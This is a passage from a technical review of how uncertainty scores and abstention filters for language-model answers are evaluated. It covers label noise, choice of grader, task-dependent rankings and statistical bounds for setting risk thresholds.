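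Percent agreement looks more impressive than kappa because it includes agreement by chance. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), two judges gave identical scores to 93 of 100 answers, and a manual check of 100 answers found that a person and the judge disagreed on fewer than 6%. If two graders each independently marked a random 80% of answers correct, they would agree on about 68% of answers by chance. In that case, 94% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.81.

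In a small check, Stacey and colleagues found that ROUGE-L, AlignScore and a judge all seemed adequate for grading short answers, but that matching human preferences on long answers was much harder.

### Random label errors

The loss from random label errors that Amit and colleagues calculated can be derived in a few steps. Suppose each label has a probability p of being flipped, regardless of the answer, and half the answers are truly correct. AUROC compares an answer labelled correct with one labelled wrong, so there are three cases:

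- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − p)². The score orders the pair correctly with probability A, its true AUROC.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability p². The pair is really the other way round, so the score seems to succeed with probability 1 − A.
- One label is wrong, with probability 2p(1 − p). Both answers are then truly correct or both truly wrong, so their order is a coin toss.

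Adding these up gives

measured AUROC = A(1 − p)² + (1 − A)p² + p(1 − p) = A(1 − 2p) + p.

With p = 0.1, this gives the drop from 0.80 to 0.74 mentioned earlier. The ranking of the methods stays the same on a large enough test set, but on a small one, sampling noise can more easily hide the narrower gaps between them.

The loss is greater when the model is usually right. Santilli and colleagues derive a version without the assumption of equal classes, which simplifies to

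measured AUROC = ½ + (A − ½)(a + b − 1),

where a is the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b is the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time and 10% of labels flip, a is 0.99 but b is only 0.5, because half the answers labelled wrong are good answers with bad labels. A true AUROC of 0.80 then measures about 0.65. A grader that seemed adequate for a weak model can therefore be too noisy for a strong one.

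### Errors that depend on the answer

The order can reverse if label errors are related to the score. The table shows six answers to questions with one-word reference answers, labelled by ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.3. The two long correct answers fall below the threshold, so they are labelled wrong. The last two columns rank the answers from most to least confident, one using a perfect score and the other using a score that ranks shorter answers first.

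| Words in answer | Truth | Label | Rank, perfect score | Rank, shortest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | correct | correct | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | correct | wrong | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | correct | wrong | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | 5 | 3 |
| 12 | wrong | wrong | 6 | 6 |

Replacing the true labels with the ROUGE labels lowers the AUROC of the perfect score from 1 to 0.5 and raises that of length from 0.75 to 1.

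Santilli and colleagues found this kind of distortion in real tests. They compared eight uncertainty methods and two length baselines, using seven correctness functions, four models and four question-answering datasets. Length was competitive with the uncertainty methods when answers were labeled by word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when they were labeled by AlignScore or the judge. The rankings of sequence probability, perplexity and probes also changed greatly.

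*The Illusion of Progress* shows how large the effect can be. These are AUROCs for Mistral 7B on NQ-Open, with no example answers in the prompt.

| Score | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy ranks last when answers are labelled with ROUGE-L and first when they are labelled by the judge. ROUGE-L labelled only 7.8% of the answers correct, compared with 39.0% for the judge. The paper reports a drop of 45.9% for perplexity, but this divides the difference by the lower value. Dividing by the higher value gives a drop of 31%.

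In the same paper, adding example answers to the prompt narrowed the gap between the two sets of labels, probably because the model's answers then looked more like the references. Duplicating sentences in Mistral's answers had the opposite effect, raising the ROUGE-based AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repeated sentences added no facts.

Answer length can still be a real sign of error. When the prompt included example answers and a judge did the grading, Mistral's average answer length over ten samples had a mean AUROC of 0.713 across three datasets, close to semantic entropy's 0.732 and well above perplexity's 0.635. Wrong answers tended to be longer. Santilli and colleagues found a different result, perhaps because they asked for one brief sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary. A length baseline therefore has to be tested on each new task.

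*The Illusion of Progress* also counts refusals as wrong answers. Llama refused 924 of 4,150 SQuAD questions when the prompt contained examples. Ranking those refusals low improves a score's measured performance, although a simple text search could find most of them. If the purpose is to catch false statements, it makes more sense to report refusals separately.

Uncertainty scores and correctness measures can share biases other than length, though these are harder to find. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could make a model less confident and also reduce an answer's overlap with the reference. Using the same language model to compute the score and judge the answers is another risk, because the model may make the same mistake in both tasks, which would make the score look better than it is.

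### A good judge can still misrank the scores

Ilia and Aziz tested whether a grader's accuracy predicts how well it ranks uncertainty scores. They had people label four models' answers to 300 trivia and search questions, some of them ambiguous. They then compared seven uncertainty scores under the human labels and under automatic ones.

For Llama 8B on trivia, stated confidence was the best score under human labels, with an AUROC of 0.92. Its AUROC fell by an average of 0.11 under graders with an F1 above 0.7 against the human labels. For Qwen 7B on trivia, entropy without grouping by meaning was the worst score, but its AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.96 under graders with an F1 below 0.3, and its average rank under those graders was 1.3 out of seven.

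Ilia and Aziz conclude that label errors hurt the most informative scores most. The noise formula predicts part of this, since it gives a larger drop for scores further above 0.5. The small samples probably contributed too. With about 100 answers for each combination of model and dataset, the score that ranks first under human labels probably does so partly by chance. Neither effect explains why a weak score would rise to 0.96, because such a rise requires label errors that are related to the score.

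Even among graders with an F1 between 0.8 and 0.9, some reproduced the human ranking of scores much better than others. A grader that makes few errors can still make most of them on one kind of answer, such as those that one score rates highly. A grader's accuracy is therefore not enough to show that it gives a fair comparison of filters.

### Choosing a grader to favour a method

Researchers can also make a method appear to perform better through their choice of correctness function. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 methods on question answering, and the top-three rates given earlier for likelihood scores come from that comparison. The table adds other methods and again compares each method's result averaged over several judges with its result under the correctness function and settings that most favoured it.

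| Method | Top-three rate, average of judges | Top-three rate, most favourable function |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum token probability | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| G-NLL | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| P(True) | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| TokenSAR | 0.062 | 0.062 |

A researcher could produce gains like these without intending to cheat, by trying several thresholds and keeping the one that gives "sensible" results. On CoQA (questions about a passage) and SQuAD, the rankings differed mainly by whether they were based on judges or on word overlap, so a paper that reports only one kind of ranking can easily reach a conclusion that the other would contradict.

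### Averaging over judges

Their first remedy is to run several judges with different models, prompts and random seeds, compute a separate AUROC from each judge's labels, and average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC reached 0.04, giving a 95% interval of about ±0.08, as large as many published differences between methods. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and adding more than about ten helped little. Judging for the whole study cost about $40 because each judge only had to write "yes" or "no".

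Averaging makes the result depend less on one judge, but it can't remove an error that all judges share. Each AUROC is also still biased towards 0.5, because it comes from noisy labels. Taking a majority vote on each label first would reduce that noise. If three judges each made independent errors on 10% of answers, the majority would be wrong on only 2.8%, and a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.78, instead of 0.74 with one judge. Real judges' errors are correlated, so the improvement would be smaller.

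Disagreement between judges can also reveal faulty questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 trivia questions on which their judges disagreed most and found that most had obvious labelling problems. One reference answer was "(Wild) at", presumably a damaged copy of "wild cat". Another question, about who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year", didn't include the year.

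### Tests that need no judge

Some real tasks have exact checks. Ielanskyi and colleagues used BigCodeBench, which runs unit tests on Python code, and COLLIE, which uses a program to check whether a text meets stated constraints. On COLLIE, the labels from most judge models produced a different ranking of the uncertainty methods than the exact check did. A valid text can have a completely different meaning from the reference, but the usual prompt has the judge decide whether the two mean the same thing. The rankings correlated with the exact one only for the largest judges, and only when the prompt called the reference an example.

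Two other tests evaluate uncertainty scores without grading any answers. One mixes ordinary questions with questions that have no answer in the passage or no settled answer at all. A good method should assign higher uncertainty to the unanswerable ones. The other test shuffles a growing share of the words in a passage and measures whether uncertainty rises too.

These labels reliably show which passages were scrambled, but not which answers are wrong. A score can separate scrambled passages from intact ones perfectly and still fail to find errors in answers about the intact ones. The model may also answer correctly from memory despite the shuffling, in which case high uncertainty would make a filter withhold a correct answer. Unanswerable questions are closer than scrambled passages to what a deployed filter has to handle.

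### Elo ratings across experiments

To combine results from many models and datasets, Ielanskyi and colleagues borrowed the Elo rating from chess. Every method starts at 1,000 points. A program repeatedly picks an experiment and two methods at random, and the method with the better result wins points from the other. If one method's rating is d points higher, its expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

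In Elo, a lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 to 91%. The ratings settled over 100,000 games. Elo can include methods tested on only some of the datasets, which is difficult with average ranks. However, a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.1, so a high rating doesn't necessarily mean a useful improvement.

No method was best on every kind of task. Simple scores were competitive in many settings, especially outside question answering. G-NLL and EigenScore, which measures how widely sampled answers spread in the model's internal representations, did well on code. P(True) didn't stand out on any task. Weighting tokens by their importance to the meaning usually made results worse. All methods did poorly on models without instruction training, and a random score rated relatively high there.

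Ielanskyi and colleagues also conclude that length normalization hurt in almost every setting except the shuffling test. Their top-three rates don't fit this conclusion for semantic entropy, where the normalized version did much better on question answering. The Elo results support the idea that the best score depends on the task more strongly than they support any general rule about normalization.

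### A labelling procedure

Anyone comparing filters on free-text answers can guard against most of these problems with a modest amount of manual work:

1. **Set the rules first.** Decide how to treat refusals, partly correct answers and questions with several valid readings. Remove questions with faulty references before looking at how the filters perform.
2. **Audit a random sample by hand.** Ilia and Aziz found that about 100 answers per model and dataset were enough to tell good graders from bad ones. The person labelling should not see the confidence scores or the automatic labels. If 6 of 100 automatic labels turn out to be wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%.
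3. **Look at which answers have wrong labels.** Check whether they are unusually long, or unusually confident under one of the scores. Then compute every score's AUROC on the audited answers twice, with the human and the automatic labels, and compare the order. With 100 answers, an AUROC near 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.04, so small changes in order mean little.
4. **Report at least two correctness functions.** They should be of different kinds, such as a judge and ROUGE-L recall, or judges from different model families if word overlap is unsuitable. Publish the prompts and thresholds, and treat a method's lead as uncertain if it appears with only one function.
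5. **Include answer length as a baseline.** If length does much better with one function than with another, the labels probably depend on length. If it does well with both and with the human labels, length really does predict errors on that task, and a more expensive score has to beat it to be worth using.

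## Which filters do best on real language tasks

No uncertainty score does best on every real task. The best choice depends mostly on the task but also on the model, so an operator can't simply take the winner from a published ranking.

### How far a ranking carries over

Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 scores on four tasks, using Mistral 7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. All three models were released in 2023 and are small by current standards. One of the four datasets, RAGTruth, limited the choice of models because its human labels cover only answers that certain older models had already written.

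| Dataset | What the model does | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| PreciseWikiQA | Answers short factual questions from memory | An answer that doesn't match the reference (refusals are left out) |
| RAGTruth | Summarizes a text, answers questions about it, or describes data | Any statement that the supplied text contradicts or doesn't support, even if it is true |
| LongWiki | Writes a long factual answer from memory | Too few claims with support in Wikipedia |
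| NonExistentRefusal | Responds to a question about something that doesn't exist | Accepting that the thing exists |

The paper compares rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. When the model stayed the same and the task changed, the average τ was only 0.09 to 0.13, so about 55% of pairs were in the same order on both tasks, against 50% by chance. When the task stayed the same and the model changed, τ was 0.71 on LongWiki, 0.66 on PreciseWikiQA, 0.34 on RAGTruth and 0.30 on NonExistentRefusal.

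Testing a filter on the intended task with a different model is therefore more informative than testing it with the intended model on a different task. However, two of the three models are versions of Llama 2, so rankings may carry over less well between less similar models.

Claim-conditioned probability and CoCoA (with sequence probability as its likelihood score) had the best combination of high average AUROC and stable rank. Plain sequence probability had a comparable average, but its rank varied more. The three scores ordered the answers similarly (Spearman correlations of at least 0.78). Sequence probability needs neither extra samples nor a second model, so it makes sense to try it first and check whether the other two improve on it.

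It was easier to predict which scores would do worst than which would do best. Density-based scores fit a bell-shaped distribution to the activations from a set of reference texts, then measure how far a new answer's activations are from its centre. Two of them, Mahalanobis distance and a relative version of it, were among the bottom five in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucination may not look unusual in the activations, since the same model writes both true and false statements.

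Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, made density more useful by measuring each token's distance, at every layer, from tokens in good answers only. They then trained a regression to predict answer quality from these distances. They report a substantial improvement over existing methods across eleven datasets. But their version needs graded answers, so it is closer to a probe than to an untrained score.

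### Short factual answers

Filters based on likelihood and agreement do best on short answers, and which of the two is better depends partly on the answer format. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) compared both on four question-answering datasets, two translation datasets and one news summary dataset. The benchmark also covers fact-checking of biographies in four languages. For scores that need token probabilities, the paper used Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B without instruction training, and measured the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR).

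On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, sequence probability was the best score for Stable LM and the second best for Mistral. Agreement scores did much worse, because samples of a single option letter can't differ much. On TriviaQA, where the model writes a short answer, agreement scores did well, and SAR was the best score for Mistral. P(True) was mostly no better than random, perhaps because the models were too small to judge their own answers.

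Vashurin and colleagues also tested scores that use only text, on GPT-4o-mini and instruction-trained versions of the other two models. Agreement clearly beat self-assessment on TriviaQA and on questions about a passage, while stated confidence did better on MMLU. Someone whose provider doesn't supply token probabilities could therefore start with agreement for free-form answers and stated confidence for multiple choice.

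The best uncertainty score can change even within a model family. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the degree-matrix score narrowly beat sequence probability on TriviaQA with Qwen3-1.7B (AUROC 0.70 against 0.68) but clearly lost with Qwen3-4B (0.76 against 0.85). With Llama 3.2 1B, it won by 0.81 to 0.62. Phillips and colleagues found similar reversals between semantic entropy and probes.

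### Answers grounded in a document

RAGTruth was the hardest of Agnimo and colleagues' four tasks for most scores. With Mistral, sequence probability, claim-conditioned probability and CoCoA were among the best. With Llama 2 13B, the number of tokens in the answer had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than every uncertainty score. AttentionScore, which uses the model's attention weights, was second at 0.69.

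Length predicts errors here partly because one unsupported statement makes the whole response count as wrong. If each sentence independently had a 10% chance of containing such a statement, 27% of three-sentence responses and 85% of 18-sentence responses would be wrong. Llama 2 13B's actual error rates were 27% in the shortest fifth of responses and 85% in the longest fifth.

Within each fifth, length had an average AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57. A length filter would therefore mostly withhold long responses, which is little use to someone who needs long summaries. Sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability had higher AUROCs within the fifths for Mistral, from 0.64 to 0.75, but were near or below chance for both Llama models.

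When a model answers from a passage, it has to find the relevant words and carry them into its answer. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, tested whether an answer is more likely to be wrong if it depends on only a few of the routes that carry this information. These routes are attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. The method has four steps:

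1. Generate one greedy answer.
2. Randomly switch off about 15% of the attention heads in one layer, and recompute the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
3. Repeat this 40 times with different heads switched off.
4. Measure how much the 40 sets of probabilities disagree, giving less weight to disagreement between words with similar meanings.

If half the runs give "Paris" a probability of 1 and half give "Lyon" a probability of 1, the disagreement is 0.69 nats before this weighting. If every run splits its probability evenly between the two cities, the disagreement is zero, although the total uncertainty is the same. The method therefore detects answers that seem certain but change when a few heads are missing.

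The table gives the range of PRRs for Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The first three datasets supply a passage, but for TriviaQA the models had to answer from memory. The last row is an adaptive version of the masking method, which also uses ten sampled answers to decide how much weight to give similarity of meaning.

| Score | CoQA | SQuAD | BabiQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
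| Sequence probability | 0.45 to 0.53 | 0.18 to 0.65 | 0.48 to 0.76 | 0.70 to 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 to 0.55 | 0.28 to 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.74 | 0.70 to 0.78 |
| P(True) | −0.05 to 0.07 | 0.07 to 0.78 | 0.20 to 0.49 | −0.11 to 0.39 |
| Attention masking | 0.53 to 0.56 | 0.31 to 0.84 | 0.29 to 0.79 | 0.66 to 0.78 |

Masking beat sequence probability for all four models on CoQA and for none of them on TriviaQA. Kim and colleagues had predicted this contrast because earlier research found that models store facts mostly outside their attention heads. The advantage on grounded questions is less certain than the contrast. The best version of the method matched or beat the strongest of 17 baselines in eight of 12 combinations of model and grounded dataset, but its lead was statistically significant in only three. For Llama 2 on BabiQA, its PRR was 0.29, half that of sequence probability.

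### Long text

Vashurin and colleagues also grouped outputs by length. The table gives PRRs across their question-answering, translation and summarization tasks, with length in characters.

| Score | 1–2 | 25–85 | 139–210 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
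| SAR | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Degree matrix | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Sequence probability is best for the shortest outputs and worst for the longest. The degree-matrix score, which averages the dissimilarity between samples, has the highest ratio in the other three groups.

For summaries, agreement scores did best, and most likelihood scores had a PRR near or below zero. The CoCoA experiments found the opposite for Llama, so it is worth testing both kinds of score before filtering summaries. For translation, agreement scores based on an entailment model did best when AlignScore measured quality, but no score was clearly best when COMET did.

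Agnimo and colleagues also found scores based on contradictions between samples useful for LongWiki's long factual answers. However, a score can do well there without detecting false statements, because the quality measure also rewards answers with more supported claims. The measure is the harmonic mean of the share of claims that Wikipedia supports and the number of supported claims divided by 32. An answer with eight claims, all supported, gets 0.4 and counts as an error because the cutoff is 0.5. An operator who cares only about false statements should grade the individual claims.

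### Mathematics and code

No family of methods is consistently best on maths. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Vashurin and colleagues found that sequence probability scored well below the best methods. Claim-conditioned probability was best for Mistral, and a combination of density and likelihood was best for Stable LM.

Ou and colleagues had models answer the same kind of problem without writing out their working. Most scores were near or below chance for the two Qwen3 models, which got only a few percent of the answers right. P(True)'s much better AURC with Qwen3-4B (0.62, compared with about 0.95 for most other scores) can't show that it is the better filter, because the 0.62 must come from a different and more accurate set of answers. If only about 4.5% of answers are correct, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of about 0.82.

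On code, self-assessment looks more promising. Ou and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of short Python problems with unit tests, and obtained these AUROCs:

| Score | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Sequence probability | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Degree matrix | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 0.04 or 0.05, not counting any difference in the answers. The Elo comparison by Ielanskyi and colleagues favoured G-NLL on code instead. Where unit tests exist, running them filters outputs better than any of these scores.

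Ou and colleagues found that graph-based agreement scores performed best on average across their three datasets and the small Qwen3 and Llama models, followed by sequence probability. With the Qwen3 models, however, both did worse than self-assessment on code.

### False premises

The only correct answer to a question about an invented animal or company is that it doesn't exist. Agnimo and colleagues found that claim-conditioned probability was competitive on such questions, while scores based on contradictions between samples did worse on them than on short factual questions. AttentionScore worked for only some models.

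Rankings also carried over less well between models on this task than on any other. The test counts a refusal as a correct response, so a score may do well by recognizing refusals, which are often short. For this reason, Agnimo and colleagues recommend comparing AttentionScore with the token count. Ideally, a filter for false premises should find the fabricated answers among responses that don't contain a refusal.

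### Larger models and reasoning models

Most of the evidence comes from models with 1 to 14 billion parameters that answer directly. Ou and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. On average, the scores worked better on DeepSeek-V3 than on the small models for trivia and maths, but worse for code.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, collected 347,496 solutions from six open reasoning models with 4 to 33 billion parameters, on questions about medicine, finance, law, maths and general reasoning. They trained several kinds of correctness predictor on ten datasets and tested them on six others.

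| What the score uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Text of the whole working | 0.672 |
| Activations, best method | 0.659 |
| Token-probability statistics | 0.639 |
| Stated confidence | 0.603 |

Even the best predictor was therefore weak. More elaborate networks for combining the activations hardly improved on simple ones, which suggests that the activations themselves limited performance. The test also used new datasets, on which probes usually do worse. Khanmohammadi and colleagues capped each solution at 4,096 tokens, so the results may not apply to models that reason for longer.

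They left out agreement among samples because generating several long solutions per question takes too much compute. Other work suggests it would have been a strong competitor. Del and colleagues did well on maths by combining it with stated confidence, and *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that its method gave the best overall selective accuracy at abstention rates from 5% to 90%.

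Published tests of the newest commercial models often cover only stated confidence, because token probabilities are unavailable. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested stated confidence in 15 such models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable. It uses the Brier score, which combines calibration with how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, so a model's place on the benchmark doesn't show how well a threshold on its stated confidence would filter errors.

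### How pooling datasets can flatter a score

A score can look good on a mixture of datasets just by separating easy datasets from hard ones, as with easy and hard outputs on SALT. Suppose a model has 90% accuracy on 100 questions from an easy dataset and 30% on 100 questions from a hard one. The score is 0.9 for every easy answer and 0.3 for every hard one. All the answers within each dataset are tied, so the AUROC there is 0.5, but pooling the datasets raises it to 0.81. A filter at half coverage releases only the easy answers, which lowers the risk from 40% to 10%.

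That improvement is real if users ask the same mixture of questions and accept getting no answers to the hard ones. The filter doesn't help someone who uses it only for the hard questions. Reporting risk within each dataset, as well as on the pool, shows the difference.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) made this comparison for content moderation. Each model decided whether to flag each of about 1,400 texts from seven benchmarks, and the confidence score was the probability of its chosen option. The last two columns give the risk at half coverage. Hu calculated the pooled figure by ranking all the texts together, and the other by filtering each benchmark separately and averaging the risks.

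| Model | Risk without a filter | Pooled | Within benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 19.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4% | 33.2% | 29.9% |

For the first four models, the two figures are close, so the filter does find errors within each benchmark. For OLMo and Llama, pooling makes the filter look worse than it is within a benchmark. This happens if a model is more confident on the benchmarks where it makes more errors.

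Hu's other results suggest that OLMo does this. On the BeaverTails benchmark it was wrong about half the time, and its calibration error of 0.446 implies an average confidence of roughly 94%. On Aegis it was wrong 31% of the time, but its average confidence was at most about 73%. A single confidence threshold therefore tends to keep a larger share of the BeaverTails decisions, even though they are wrong more often.

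Hu also tried rescaling each benchmark's confidence scores to the same mean and spread before pooling them. This lowered the risk for OLMo and Llama, but raised it from 4.4% to 11.2% for Qwen2.5-32B. Rescaling removes both misleading and useful differences between benchmarks. An operator who has labelled examples of each kind of input can instead set a separate threshold for each kind.

The same problem may affect LM-Polygraph's comparison by output length, because each length group can mix several tasks. Some of the degree-matrix score's lead on longer outputs could come from distinguishing translations from summaries. In Hu's comparison, token probability had a lower AURC than either stated confidence or agreement among five samples for all six models, as one would expect when a model chooses between two options.

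### Making a claim less specific

Withholding a whole biography because of one doubtful date wastes everything else in it. Deleting only the doubtful claim keeps more, but still loses the part of the claim that the model does know. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, propose selective abstraction, which replaces a doubtful claim with a vaguer one:

1. The model writes its answer and splits it into short factual claims.
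2. It states its confidence in each claim.
3. For each claim below the threshold, it writes a series of less and less specific versions and states its confidence in each.
4. The system keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if none qualifies, and the model joins the results into a new text.

Suppose the model writes that Amelia Earhart was born on July 24, 1897, and its confidence in that date is 60%. Its confidence is 80% for "in July 1897" and 92% for "in 1897". With a threshold of 85%, the new text gives only the year.

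Coverage can't be the fraction of questions answered here, because every answer loses some detail. Goren and colleagues instead measure how much information the new text keeps. If N people are in the Wikidata database and n of them fit a claim about a person, the claim's information is

1 − log n / log N.

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information value of 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so replacing "London" with "England" keeps about 70% of the information. A text's coverage is the total information in its claims divided by the total in the original. Risk is the share of claims that an automatic fact-checker can't support from Wikipedia.

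The tests covered five models, including GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, on biographies and on questions from 38 subjects. Compared with deleting the doubtful claims, selective abstraction lowered AURC by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on the questions. The largest gain was on GPT-5.2's biographies, where AURC fell from 0.116 to 0.075. Compared with letting the model rewrite each doubtful claim freely, without a series of versions, selective abstraction lowered AURC by only 7% on biographies and 8% on the questions.

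An even simpler alternative is to prompt the model to revise its whole answer and remove or soften anything uncertain. At matched coverage, the risk was higher with this prompt than with selective abstraction, by an average of 11 percentage points on biographies and 4 on the other questions. On those other questions, however, the risk was nearly the same for GPT-5.2 and 2 points lower with the prompt for gpt-oss-20b. The prompt is therefore worth trying first, though it gives no threshold for controlling the trade-off between risk and coverage.

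Some of the measured gain may come from the fact-checker. Its verdicts agreed well with human labels on 500 claims, but it marks a claim as wrong when it finds no evidence either way. A vaguer claim is easier to confirm, so abstraction can lower the measured risk even when the original claim was true.

People and language-model judges generally preferred the less specific texts, though the strength of the preference varied between models. The extra steps took about as much time as having the model reason longer, and reduced risk more. Stated confidence worked better for this purpose than token probabilities or P(True). However, a false claim with high stated confidence passes unchanged, because the system makes a claim vaguer only when its confidence is below the threshold.

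## Setting the threshold for a target error rate

Once an operator has chosen a score, the threshold decides how many errors get through. Suppose the aim is that at most 5% of released answers are wrong. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect questions like those that users will ask, and label the model's answers correct or wrong. Keep some of them aside as a test set and use the rest as a calibration set.
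2. Choose the target error rate.
3. Find the loosest threshold that meets the target on the calibration set.
4. Keep that threshold and measure its risk and coverage on the test set.

The error rate measured in step 3 understates the true rate, because the search favours thresholds that happened to do well on those particular questions. A threshold with a true risk of 7% produces five or fewer errors among 100 released answers 29% of the time. If the search tried ten such thresholds, each on its own 100 answers, at least one would pass 97% of the time. Neighbouring thresholds share most of their answers, so the real figure is lower, but still above 29%.

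The test set gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate only the first time it is used. If an operator sees a bad result, moves the threshold and tests again on the same questions, those questions have become calibration data. Target calibration error, described earlier, only measures how far a filter missed its target, whereas the methods below add a safety margin in step 3.

### A bound for one threshold

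Suppose the operator fixes a threshold before seeing any labels, and none of the n released answers is wrong. If the true risk were r, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 5%, this is 5.1% with 58 answers and 4.8% with 59. The operator therefore needs 59 released answers with no errors to claim a risk below 5% with 95% confidence. At 20% coverage, that means labelling about 295 questions.

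If k of the n answers are wrong, the upper bound on the risk is the value b that solves

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summing over j from 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low (5% here). Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. Claiming a risk below 5% takes 93 released answers if one is wrong and 124 if two are. Five errors in 100 answers give a bound of 10.2%, twice the observed rate.

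Simpler formulas need much more data. Hoeffding's bound adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate, which gives 16% for 59 answers without an error. Reaching 5% would take 600 such answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses both the Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson bounds and notes that Clopper–Pearson is often better for small sets of released answers.

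### Searching over many thresholds

The bound loses its stated confidence if the operator tries several thresholds and keeps one that passes. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk, limits the number of attempts and makes each test stricter. It sorts the m calibration answers by confidence and tests the threshold in the middle. If the bound is below the target, it tries a looser threshold next; otherwise, it tries a stricter one. Each step halves the remaining range.

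The search takes log₂ m tests, rounded up, and each test uses δ divided by that number. With 1,000 answers there are ten tests, so an overall δ of 5% leaves 0.5% for each. A threshold with no errors then needs 104 released answers to certify a 5% risk, instead of the 59 needed for a single test at the full δ. Dividing δ among all 1,000 possible thresholds, known as a Bonferroni correction, would raise this to 194.

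Geifman and El-Yaniv tried the algorithm on CIFAR-10 with about 5,000 calibration images, a target error rate of 1% and 99.9% confidence. The filter released 79% of the test images, and the classifier got 0.92% of those wrong. But the reported bound of 0.99% looks too low. The calibration results imply about 31 errors among 3,900 released images, for which the formula gives a bound of about 1.5%.

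The algorithm's proof treats the tested thresholds as fixed in advance, although each depends on the result of the previous test, so the stated confidence isn't quite exact. The binary search can also end at a threshold that misses the target, because it assumes that selective risk rises with coverage. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, point out that this isn't always true. The operator should therefore check the bound that the algorithm returns.

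Fixed-sequence testing avoids both problems. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each threshold as a hypothesis to test. The operator lists the thresholds in advance, usually from strictest to loosest, tests each one in order at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ, however long the list is.

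However, the procedure may stop too early. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026), on software that silences hospital alarms, reports that an earlier version using this procedure certified none of 45 combinations of data split and risk target. The strictest threshold usually silenced no alarms, so the first test had no data and failed. One remedy is to start at a threshold that releases enough answers to pass. Another, used in *I-CALM* (2026), is to start from several places on the list and divide δ among them.

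Some published methods don't correct for searching over thresholds. *COIN* (2025) uses the loosest threshold whose own bound meets the target, on the grounds that risk typically rises as the threshold loosens. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) also requires the bound at every stricter threshold to meet the target, which amounts to fixed-sequence testing.

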